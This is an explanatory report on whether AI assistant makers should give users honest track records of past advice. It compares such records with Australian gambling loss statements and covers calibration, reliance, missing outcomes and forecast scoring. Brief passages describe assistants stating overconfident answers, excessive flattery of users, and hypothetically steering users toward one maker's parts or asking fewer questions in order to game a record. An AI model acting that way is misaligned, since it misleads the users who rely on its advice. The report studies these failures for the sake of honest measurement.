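# Should AI assistants give users honest track records of their own advice?

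## What a track record of advice is

A track record of advice is a summary of how an adviser's past advice turned out, over a stated period and set of cases. For example, it might show that an adviser answered 40 repair questions last year, that the outcomes of 22 are known, and that the advice was correct in 17 of those. This report is about whether companies that make AI assistants, which are conversational programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, should give users honest records of this kind. The nearest existing model is in gambling, where online bookmakers in Australia send each active customer a monthly summary of money staked, won and lost.

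People take a great deal of advice from AI assistants. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's own data, that practical guidance made up 28.1% of consumer requests to ChatGPT in September 2026. That category, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions, has been the largest every month since March 2025. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that Americans also use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn more about lab results. Nearly all of those users call the information helpful. Helpful information isn't necessarily correct, though, and most people who call an answer helpful have had no way to check it.

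Suppose a woman has asked one assistant for advice about 300 times over a year. In January she asked whether to pay off her car loan early or build up savings first. In March she described a rash and asked whether she needed a doctor. In June her dishwasher stopped draining, and the assistant suggested cleaning the filter and then checking the hose. The dishwasher now drains. The rash went away, as it might have done anyway. She may never find out whether the advice about the loan was right. If a friend asked her how often the assistant is right, she could give only a rough impression.

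In December 2025, OpenAI offered many ChatGPT users a recap called Your Year with ChatGPT. *ChatGPT rolls out Spotify Wrapped-style 2025 recap for millions of users* (Farrant, 2025) lists its figures as total messages, images generated, the user's chattiest day and the number of em-dashes exchanged. OpenAI's help page, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, describes a reflection on how the person used the product and the broad themes of their conversations. Neither source mentions a count of correct answers. The recap works only for people who let ChatGPT refer to their past chats, so OpenAI already has a record of the advice it gave them. A track record would also need the outcomes of that advice, which the assistant mostly cannot observe.

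### Four figures that people confuse

Four numbers might seem to answer the friend's question: a benchmark score, an error rate across all users, a personal record, and the confidence attached to a single answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that developers use to compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It also lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, up from 65.7% for the previous model. The woman can learn from such figures that the new model is better than the old one at certain things, but not how often it is right about dishwashers. Somebody else picked the test problems and made sure that each contained what a solver needs, whereas she may forget to mention the make of the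 machine or the medicine she takes. Some benchmarks are closer to what she would ask. OpenAI's safety document for the same model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has a section on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, though its questions are still not hers.

An error rate across all users is the share of answers in real use that were wrong. A company could estimate it by having experts or another model grade a random sample of conversations. OpenAI already samples a million messages a month and has a language model sort them by subject, which produced the topic figures above. Sorting by correctness is harder because the grader has to know the right answer. This error rate would at least reflect questions as people really ask them, including the vague wording.

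The weakness of an overall error rate is that it averages over everyone. If an assistant erred in 4% of all answers but in 25% of answers about the tax rules of small countries, the 4% figure would badly mislead a user who lives in one of those countries and asks mainly about tax. The rate also depends on which conversations are sampled. The system card reports separately on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in conversations that users had flagged. A rate over flagged conversations helps developers fix mistakes, but it is a poor guide to ordinary use because these are mostly conversations in which somebody suspected a mistake, and they leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

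A personal record covers one user's own questions, asked in that user's own way. This is what most people would understand by a track record, and it corresponds most naturally to the bookmaker's statement. But a single user's record may include too few cases to measure accuracy precisely. If the woman learned how 12 of her health questions turned out, and the advice was right in 10, her record would show 83%, but a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 52% to 98%. The company may also have replaced the model halfway through the year, in which case part of her record describes an assistant she no longer uses.

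Confidence is the probability that an adviser assigns to one particular answer, as in "70% likely that the drain pump has failed". It is the only one of the four figures that concerns her current question, and she has it before she acts. But she cannot check it from this case alone. Finding that the pump works would not refute the estimate, because answers given at 70% should be wrong three times in ten. To judge how far to trust the number, she would need to know how often earlier answers at 70% were right, which is a kind of track record.

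### Accuracy, calibration and reliance

Accuracy is the share of answers or predictions that proved correct. In the repair example, it is 17 out of 22, or 77%. A stated accuracy is one that a company gives users, as opposed to one they work out from experience.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. Written out, an adviser is calibrated if, for every probability *p*,

P(answer is correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*.

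If a well-calibrated assistant gives 50 answers at 80% confidence, about 40 of them should be right. High accuracy and good calibration don't always occur together. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user pick out the bad answers. Another assistant might be right 95% of the time and attach 99.9% confidence to every answer. It is far more accurate but overconfident, because it is wrong 50 times in a thousand answers when its stated confidence implies one error.

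Outcome feedback means learning, after a decision, whether the advice was right. The woman gets it when a technician opens the dishwasher and finds that the pump works. A track record adds up many such results, so it can't be more complete than the feedback that went into it.

The remaining terms describe what the user does with the advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when she buys a pump she did not need. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as when she ignores a correct suggestion to see a doctor. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers score these errors in several ways. The simplest method uses only the person's final decision. A more demanding one also records what the person thought before seeing the advice, and counts only the cases where that first view differed from the advice. For the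 dishwasher, those cases are as follows.

| Her first guess | The assistant's advice | What she does | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps to her guess | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps to her guess | Correct self-reliance |

When a user's own guess agrees with the assistant's advice, following the advice shows little about whether she can tell good answers from bad ones. A track record that totals a year's correct answers also includes many she would have reached alone, so a high total does not by itself measure how much the assistant helped.

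Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement, and not otherwise. If the assistant is right about appliance faults nine times in ten and the woman's own guesses are right half the time, she should follow it on appliances. If she is more likely than the assistant to be right about her children's allergies, she should overrule it there. Calibrated reliance depends on the odds when she decides, but researchers score over-reliance and under-reliance afterwards, once they know the correct answer, so they can count a calibrated decision as a mistake. If she follows the assistant on every appliance fault, she will accept wrong advice about one time in ten, and a researcher would mark each of those cases as over-reliance, even though she had no better policy unless something could warn her which answers were doubtful.

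A track record helps users decide whether to rely on an assistant, which is a narrower question than whether to trust it. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) describe relying on something as predicting its behaviour from its past performance. They say trust also involves beliefs about whose interests the adviser serves, and argue that users need evidence of both competence and aligned interests before their trust in an assistant is justified. A track record is mainly evidence of competence. An assistant's advice could fix 95% of dishwashers while steering users towards one manufacturer's overpriced parts, and a count of successful repairs would not reveal the steering.

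### What a loss statement contains

A loss statement is a gambling operator's summary of what a customer staked, won and lost. Regulators call it an activity statement. The Australian Governments' *National Consumer Protection Framework for Online Wagering in Australia* (2018), updated in 2022, sets unusually detailed rules for these statements. Online bookmakers must email one every month to each customer whose account had a transaction that month. It has to show the amount spent, wins and losses, the number of bets, the overall net result, deposits, withdrawals and balances. It must also include a graph of spending against results over six months and links to support services. The emailed statement is free and may not include marketing. Losses should appear in red and wins in black, with no green.

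The Department of Social Services' *Activity Statement prototype* illustrates this with a sample month. The imaginary customer begins August 2020 with $100, withdraws $200 after an early win, later deposits $500, and places 22 bets totaling $1,170. Six bets win, for a profit of $570, and the losing bets cost $880. The customer therefore loses $310 overall and finishes the month with $90.

A bettor who kept no accounts might mainly remember winning $180 on the first bet that month and $100 on a horse three weeks later, but the statement also shows his losses. *Better Choices* (2020), by the Australian government's behavioural economics team, BETA, lists selective recall among the biases behind gambling choices, because people tend to remember wins better than losses.

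Statements can be confusing even when the sums are exact. The Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), a state regulator, reviewed the statements of 12 bookmakers and was concerned that some presented information in unclear and easily misunderstood ways. The VGCCC's *National Consumer Protection Framework (NCPF)* (2024) therefore defines each heading. "You Won", for instance, is the payout from winning bets less the stake. In the sample month, winning bets paid out $750, including the customer's own $180 stake, so an operator that reported payouts as winnings would have overstated them by nearly a third. Free bets that lose count as zero, so they don't add to the customer's net loss. According to the VGCCC's *Wagering account holders to be better informed*, bookmakers have had to comply since April 2024, and each statement that breaks the rules could bring a penalty of $11,538.60.

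### How far the comparison holds

The loss statement is a useful comparison because it is an accurate personal record from a firm that may lose money if the customer acts on it. The Department of Social Services says the statement is meant to help people reflect on their betting and make decisions about it, and a customer who reflects may well bet less. An AI company could face a similar conflict if an honest record led subscribers to use its product less. Manzini and colleagues note that where two parties' interests may compete, philosophers of trust recommend assurances and guarantees in place of trust. Australia's rules on the statement's headings and colours are such guarantees.

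The two records differ a good deal in other respects. The operator already has an exact figure for the gambler's loss, while an AI company seldom learns how its advice turned out. Sums of money can also be added together, but there is no obvious way to add a mended dishwasher to a missed diagnosis, and a plain percentage would count them equally. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise, is simple for a bet because the customer would still have the stake, but nobody knows whether the rash would have gone away without the advice. Finally, the bookmaker's statement records the customer's own choices, whereas a track record of advice is about the adviser.

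Many bettors also pay for enjoyment. A customer who reads that he lost $310 in August can reasonably decide that the month's racing was worth it and keep betting. Wrong advice about a loan rarely brings any enjoyment, so an accuracy figure is a more direct measure of whether an assistant is worth consulting than a loss figure is of whether betting is worthwhile. Some users will also value the assistant's speed or companionship.

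The largest difference is in how readers should respond to the record. Bets lose money on average, and BETA treats losses as the inevitable result of continued gambling. A loss statement therefore points nearly every reader towards betting less, and a regulator can reasonably take a fall in betting as a sign of success. AI advice is often good, so an honest record might give the woman reason to consult the assistant more about repairs and less about tax. A fall in her total use would show neither success nor failure. If she read a list of the assistant's 20 worst mistakes, stopped using it, and went back to guesses about appliances that are right half the time, she could end up worse off even if the whole list was accurate.

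## How an accurate record should change a user's decisions

Suppose the dishwasher stops draining again. The woman suspects a blocked hose, but the assistant suggests that the pump has failed. If she can act on only one answer, and either mistake would cost her the same, calibrated reliance means following the assistant if

P(assistant is right) > P(she is right).

She can use ordinary accuracy figures for this comparison. They include questions on which she and the assistant agree, but each agreed answer adds the same amount to both scores, so the one with the higher score is also right more often when they disagree.

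*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) builds a model of AI advice on the same rule and notes that it extends to cases where some mistakes are worse than others. With her rash, an unnecessary visit to a doctor might cost $100 in fees and time, while an untreated infection might cost the equivalent of $2,000. If *q* is the chance that the rash is serious, staying at home costs her 2,000*q* on average and going costs 100(1 − *q*), so she should go whenever *q* is above 100/2,100, or about 5%. If the assistant calls the rash harmless and 90% of such reassurances prove correct, the chance that it is serious is 10%. That is above her threshold, so she should see a doctor even though the assistant is probably right. She needs to know how often the assistant's reassurances were wrong, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show because it counts false alarms and false reassurances equally.

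### Overall and split records

Imagine a user who is right 70% of the time, on routine and hard questions alike. The assistant is right 80% of the time overall, but does much better on routine questions than on hard ones.

| Policy | Routine questions (60% of the total) | Hard questions (40%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use her own answer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Always follow the assistant | 95% | 57.5% | 80% |
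| Follow it on routine questions only | 95% | 70% | 85% |

The last figure is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. If she knows only the overall figure, her best policy is to follow the assistant every time, because 80% is better than 70% and she has no reason to treat any question differently. With a record split by type of question, she can overrule it on the hard ones, which gives her 255 right answers over 300 questions instead of 240.

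The extra 15 answers depend on her own accuracy as well as the assistant's. If she were right on 80% of routine questions and 55% of hard ones, she would still average 70%, but the assistant would beat her on both types. She should then always follow it, and the split record would not help her. She also has to recognise which type of question she is asking, which may be difficult if the hard ones look routine.

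Splitting a record also leaves fewer cases in each part. If the assistant was right on 23 of 40 hard questions, its score is 57.5%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 41% to 73%, so the user could not rule out that it is as good as she is. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes an introductory card that breaks down an AI's performance by conditions such as night or rain, and warns that many such differences might become insignificant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, in the research behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, a few participants found overall performance figures too general, and one valued a breakdown by road and weather because it showed how confident to be on rainy days.

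Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a record split by category on 225 online participants. The tasks were to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images and identify birds. One group worked alone, another had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, and a third also saw the AI's accuracy on its weak categories when those cases came up. The simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one weak category and one of five in another.

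On both the review and bird tasks, people with the split record did better than people without AI. They did not do significantly better overall than people who had only the 90% figure, so the result supports splitting less strongly than the worked example might suggest. The clearest benefit came with two similar woodpeckers, where people with only the overall figure accepted AI mistakes that people with the split record avoided. In the review task, the warnings produced no significant improvement on the weak categories, apparently because participants didn't know what to do with them. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who reversed the AI's verdict in its worst category would have been right 80% of the time.

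### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the rule into a standard for experiments. The baseline is the score from always using the more accurate of the person and the AI, which is 80% in the worked example. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between their answers in each case, using the same information as the person. If the type of question is the only clue, the benchmark is 85%.

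They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she takes the AI's answer. If the user and the assistant disagree equally often on both types of question, the ideal level in the example is 60%. Guo and colleagues then divide the person's shortfall into two parts:

R − B = (R − Rᵐ) + (Rᵐ − B).

R is the benchmark, B is the person's actual score, and Rᵐ is the best score anyone could get with that person's reliance level. The first bracket is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The second is discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong questions. Dividing both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark makes experiments comparable.

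Suppose Ann always follows the assistant and scores 80%. Her five-point shortfall is all reliance loss. Ben follows it in exactly 60% of disagreements but chooses them at random, so he scores 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70% = 76%. He has the ideal reliance level but still does worse than Ann, with nine points of discrimination loss. Seeing an overall accuracy figure could lead Ben to copy Ann and reach 80%, but neither could reach 85% without knowing which questions to treat differently.

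This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did accept the AI's answers too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, so better knowledge of the AI's average accuracy would probably not have helped much.

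The size of the discrimination loss is less certain. Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark from the experiment's own results, so their ideal decision-maker came close to knowing the correct answers in advance, which no real record could make possible. But they reached the same conclusions with a coarser estimate that grouped similar cases.

In another reanalysis, of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI beat people so consistently that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. People had little to gain from overruling the AI, so an overall figure would have been almost enough. A split record is most useful when the user is better than the assistant at something.

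People can also fail to use much of the help an AI gives them. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment in which the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value that a perfectly informed decision-maker could have used. People's decisions captured about 15% of the full value without the AI and only 30% with it.

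### What a record is worth

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) treats information as valuable to the extent that somebody could, in theory, use it to make better decisions. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate the value of an AI's advice by subtraction: how well a person could do with it, minus how well she could do with what she already knew. The same subtraction works for a record:

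value of a record = expected score with it − expected score without it.

For the user who is right 70% of the time, the gain from learning the assistant's true accuracy would be as follows.

| She believed the assistant's accuracy was | It is really | Her score before | Her score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80%, following it | 80%, following it | 0 |
| 95% | 80% | 80%, following it | 80%, following it | 0 |
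| 60% | 80% | 70%, using her own answers | 80%, following it | 10 points |
| 90% | 50% | 50%, following it | 70%, using her own answers | 20 points |

An accurate record helps a user only if it changes whether she follows the assistant's advice. If she believes the assistant is right 95% of the time and the truth is 80%, she should still follow it as long as her own accuracy is below 80%. The record helps when she was wrong about whether the assistant is more accurate than she is. The gain is then the difference between their accuracies, so it is largest for users who had been relying on the much less accurate of the two.

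A user who is merely unsure how accurate the assistant is can also expect to gain from seeing its record. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own and thinks the assistant is equally likely to be 65% or 95% accurate. Without the record, she should follow the assistant and expect to be right 80% of the time. With the record, she would follow it only if it were 95% accurate, and could expect to be right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 95% = 82.5% of the time, a gain of 2.5 percentage points.

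Ordinary use may not correct a user's mistaken beliefs. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had 300 people write plans for events and randomly gave some of them AI advice. The advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves, but those who relied on it failed to check the output thoroughly and missed key information. The rule compares the assistant's accuracy with the user's own, so somebody who overrates both could follow the assistant's advice too often or too rarely. A record of that advice corrects only the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy.

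Some people would make the same decision whatever the track record showed. A bettor may enjoy the races whatever he believes about his returns, and some people under-use an AI that they know to be accurate. A user who can only guess at random should follow any assistant that does better than chance, unless she can ask somebody else. In that case, she may need to compare the assistant with a plumber or a doctor, allowing for the fee.

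In theory, extra information cannot hurt an ideal user, who could always ignore it, but Amin and colleagues show that it can hurt people who treat an AI's advice as independent evidence when that advice draws on sources they have already used. A woman who reads a web page about rashes and then gets the page's advice from the assistant may count it twice. An impressive record could make this worse by giving the repeated advice more weight.

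Another danger is that the user stops checking. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much effort to put into gathering more information. They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or well, but that it can when there are three. In their example, a treatment helps mild cases slightly and severe cases greatly but harms a third group, and advice can seem decisive enough to stop a doctor from ordering a useful test. A high accuracy figure might likewise stop a user from looking up a drug's dose. Their measure leaves out the effort she saves, though, and for a trivial question she might reasonably accept a slightly worse answer to save that effort.

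### From the record to a decision

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, argue that a disclosure rule works only if people see the new information, understand it and build it into their choices. A user must also believe a track record, and it must differ from what she already thought. That makes five conditions:

1. She sees the record. An email that she deletes unread changes nothing.
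2. She understands it. If it reports 17 correct answers out of 22 known outcomes, she should not read this as 77% of everything the assistant told her.
3. She believes it. She may suspect that the company chose flattering cases.
4. It contradicts her earlier belief by enough to matter.
5. It bears on a choice that she still has to make, and she acts on it.

*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of psychological research, finds that people have limited attention, that their motives affect what they attend to, and that they misjudge probabilities, all of which can shrink the effect of a disclosure or even reverse it. The review also finds that disclosure often has a larger effect on the firms that must disclose than on the people who receive the information. A record that few users read might therefore still lead a company to improve its product.

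A record may change few users' decisions, because some users drop out at each step. Suppose half of users open the record, 80% of those understand it, and 80% of those believe it. Suppose also that 30% of those who believe it had a belief that needed correcting, and half of these face a relevant choice and act on the record. The record then changes decisions for about 5% of users (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5). If each of them gains ten percentage points of accuracy, the average gain across all users is about half a point, which an experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss.

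An experiment that finds no effect may therefore have failed at any of the five conditions, and each failure would need a different remedy. For example, clearer wording doesn't help people who never open the email. Laboratory experiments usually show participants the figure on screen, so they are better evidence of how people respond to a record they have seen than of how many would look at it.

### Confidence in each answer as an alternative

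Instead of a track record, the assistant could give its confidence in each answer, so the user would not need to work out whether her question was routine or hard. Li and Steyvers tested how much this can help. They asked 110 people to judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, then showed them an AI's answer and its confidence and let them revise. Four versions of the AI were each right 66% of the time, but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final answers were right 67% of the time when the AI's confidence was unrelated to correctness, and 78% of the time when it separated right from wrong almost perfectly. A fifth version was right only 55% of the time, but its confidence was as informative as that of the best version, and its users also reached 78%.

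An overall record would have shown the same 66% for the first four versions and ranked the fifth version last. This is strong evidence that good confidence estimates can be more useful than an average. But participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. The experiment was also based on a model in which users know how often answers at each level of confidence are correct. People who use an assistant at home rarely get that feedback or know those rates.

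Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found less benefit. They gave some participants the AI's probability for every possible answer and others only its chosen answer. On visual puzzles, people did not do significantly better with the probabilities. On law-school logic questions, they scored 47% with the probabilities and 48.5% without them. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

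Stated confidence can also be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which on average stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, most of them newer, and scored them by the squared gap between stated probability and result. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of six leading models either didn't help predict which of their answers were right or tended to be higher on wrong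 answers.

A record that groups past answers by stated confidence would let a user correct for errors in that confidence. Suppose the assistant gave 50 answers at 90% confidence and 38 were right. She should read its "90%" as about 76%. If she is right 80% of the time on such questions, she should keep her own answer when the two disagree, though the stated 90% would have led her to give it up. The correction could still mislead her if the record pooled every subject, because answers given at 90% might be right 95% of the time on appliances and 60% of the time on tax. Splitting the record by subject as well would avoid that problem, but it would require far more answers with known outcomes.

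## Whether an assistant can measure its own record honestly

To collect enough known outcomes for a track record, a company would have to decide which answers count as advice, define success in advance, find out what happened, score the result, and compare it with what would have happened without the advice. All five steps are practical for forecasts, but hardly any are practical for relationship advice.

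### What counts as advice, and as success

An assistant's track record depends on what counts as advice. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, counts a conversation as guidance only if people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives. About 6% of conversations met that definition, whereas OpenAI's broader category of practical guidance covers 28% of consumer requests to ChatGPT. The two products have different users, but the definitions probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic's definition would exclude a question about what a lab result means, although a wrong answer could do real harm.

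Sorting answers is also error-prone. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a language model to separate shopping answers that recommended a store or product from those that only mentioned a store. A human reader who checked 102 of these labels agreed with 75% of them and thought 29% of the answers labeled as recommendations were only mentions.

A company also needs to choose its success criterion before it sees the results, because the same advice can look good by one measure and useless by another. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed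 it. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. But the advice did not improve people's well-being more than the chat about hobbies did. A company that chose its criterion afterwards could report the first two results and leave out the third. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that studies specify what would count as an adverse change, and warns against confusing changes in behaviour with outcomes.

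Good advice can also have a disappointing result. Suppose an assistant tells ten people with a rash to see a doctor, and one of them has a serious infection. At the costs assumed earlier, a visit is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious infection is above about 5%, so the assistant was right to send all ten. A crude record would still count nine of the visits as wasted.

One alternative is to grade the advice itself. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane that compares AI advice on saving and investing with the recommendations of standard economic models. This method doesn't require tracking anyone's finances, but its grades are only as good as the models.

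Some useful advice can't be checked against a right answer. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a tentative note from a research group, argues that an adviser sometimes helps most by asking questions or pointing out options the user has missed. If the woman asks whether to leave her job, the assistant might ask what she dislikes about it, and she might decide to change teams instead. Nobody could mark that question right or wrong, so if developers trained the assistant to improve its record, it might ask fewer such questions.

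### Missing outcomes

Missing outcomes are cases in which the adviser never learns how its advice turned out. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people wanted help with a purchase, mostly hotel stays and travel. In 49 of them (73%), the user never wrote about the purchase again. The other 18 contained 47 later messages, in which no one reported buying something or giving up. The assistant had suggested options or places to buy in 52 of the 67 conversations, but the log didn't record the buyer's decision in any of them. The sample was small and came from a commercial database, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Tannenbaum sensibly treats a missing reaction as unknown rather than as a failure.

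Rating buttons add little evidence about whether an assistant's advice worked. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a chat tool for software developers rated about 0.6% of its responses, in 2% of their conversations. A thumbs-up also shows only that the user liked the answer, and users often give one before they have tried the advice.

Missing outcomes would matter less if successes and failures were equally likely to go missing. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 700 succeed. If users report 40% of successes and 10% of failures, the company hears about 280 successes and 30 failures, and its record shows 280/310, or about 90%. With the reporting rates reversed, it hears about 70 successes and 120 failures, and the record shows about 37%. In general,

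recorded odds of success = true odds × (share of successes reported ÷ share of failures reported).

The true odds of success here are 700 to 300, or 2.33. Users report successes at four times the rate they report failures, so the record shows odds of 9.33, or a success rate of about 90%. Only the ratio of the reporting rates matters, so the record would still show 90% if users reported 80% of successes and 20% of failures. More users wouldn't correct the error. With a million pieces of advice and 310,000 reports, the 95% interval would extend only about a tenth of a point on either side of 90%, but the figure would still be 20 points too high.

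It is hard to know whether relying on user feedback would make an assistant's record look too good or too bad. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) finds that later messages in real chatbot conversations often contain negative feedback and that positive feedback is rare, which would make the record look too bad. But people who complain during a conversation usually still want help. Someone who loses money on the advice six months later may cancel her subscription without saying why, which would make the record look too good.

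A company could show how much the unknown cases matter by counting them all as failures and then all as successes. In the example with 310 reports, that gives a success rate between 28% and 97%, an honest range but a nearly useless one. A better method is to choose cases at random before anyone knows how they turned out, and then work hard to learn the outcomes. If the company followed up 400 of the 1,000 cases, learned 380 outcomes and found 266 successes, it would report a success rate of 70%. Depending on the 20 unknown outcomes, the true rate for the sample would be between 66.5% and 71.5%.

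Such follow-up is realistic over a few weeks. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of the participants they had recruited through a research platform. Over longer periods it gets much harder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and heard back from only 439 (37%) about a year later. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but any such correction relies on assumptions about who left. A company could therefore learn fairly reliably whether users' dishwashers drained, but would struggle to learn whether their mortgages suited them.

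### Small samples

Even with every outcome known, a short record is imprecise. If an assistant was right in 30 of 40 cases, its record shows 75%, but a 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 60% to 86%. (This uses the Wilson method, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula.)

Comparing two records takes many more cases. To tell an assistant that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, the number of scored cases needed for each is roughly

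n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,100.

The 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

The woman asks her assistant about 300 questions a year. Even if she learned how every answer turned out, she would need almost four years to collect 1,100 cases, and the company would replace the model long before that. A new model can behave quite differently from the last. Anthropic found that its Opus 4.7 model excessively agreed with or praised users half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. If the company changes models every four months, she will ask each one about 100 questions. If she reports one outcome in five, each model will have only 20 scored cases. If 15 of those 20 answers were correct, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to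 89%.

Most users therefore can't get a precise personal record, but a company with millions of users could easily find 1,100 cases on a common topic. It could then weight the assistant's accuracy on each topic by how often a person asks about it. If half of the woman's questions concern repairs, 30% health and 20% tax, and the assistant is right on 90%, 80% and 60% of these respectively, its expected accuracy for her is 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 81%. This estimate wouldn't reflect how well she describes her own problems, but it would be far more precise than a percentage from 20 cases.

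### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose a woman invests $10,000 in a fund the assistant recommends, and a year later the fund has gained 6%. The tip would count as a success in a record of profitable tips. But the market gained 9% that year, so if she would otherwise have bought a fund that tracked the market, she would have earned $900 instead of $600, and the tip cost her $300. If she would otherwise have left the money in a savings account at 3%, the tip earned her an extra $300. An honest record therefore has to state what it assumes she would have done without the tip.

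A company could make a null result look like evidence that its advice works by leaving out the control group. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who followed the chatbot's personal advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than people who did not follow it. The gap was just as large in the control group, where people had talked only about hobbies. It may arise because people who follow advice are already more ready to change their lives, or because they think researchers want to hear good news.

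Companies rarely have a control group. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who people would have asked instead, and it suggests interviewing users afterwards. Interviews could supply many of the missing outcomes, but they are weaker evidence of what users would have done without Claude, because users may not know.

Iannelli and Ai found a partial substitute. They compared people's browsing after an AI shopping answer with the same people's browsing in earlier weeks. Within a day, 2.07% of answers that named a specific product led to a visit to that product's page, against 0.02% in the earlier weeks. On days when shoppers opened a product page at the store named in their answer, 44% of those days included a view of a product from that answer, while only 1.5% included a view of a product from a similar answer given to somebody else.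 This is good evidence that the answers influenced what people looked at, but it doesn't show whether they bought the product or liked it. Iannelli and Ai suggest a stronger test, in which the assistant picks at random which of several suitable products to name.

A company could randomly assign users one of two reasonable dishwasher repairs, but it could hardly withhold sound medical advice to create a control group. An easier option is to ask some users for their own best guess before they see the assistant's answer. The company could then compare the assistant's accuracy with the users' own, which users need to know to decide how much to rely on it. This would still not show how the assistant compares with the plumber or doctor some users would otherwise have called.

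### Scoring forecasts, and how to cheat

A count of right and wrong answers ignores confidence. The Brier score includes it by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drain pump has failed | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
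| The rash will clear within a week | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| The repair will cost over $200 | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.18. An adviser who always stated 50% would score 0.25.

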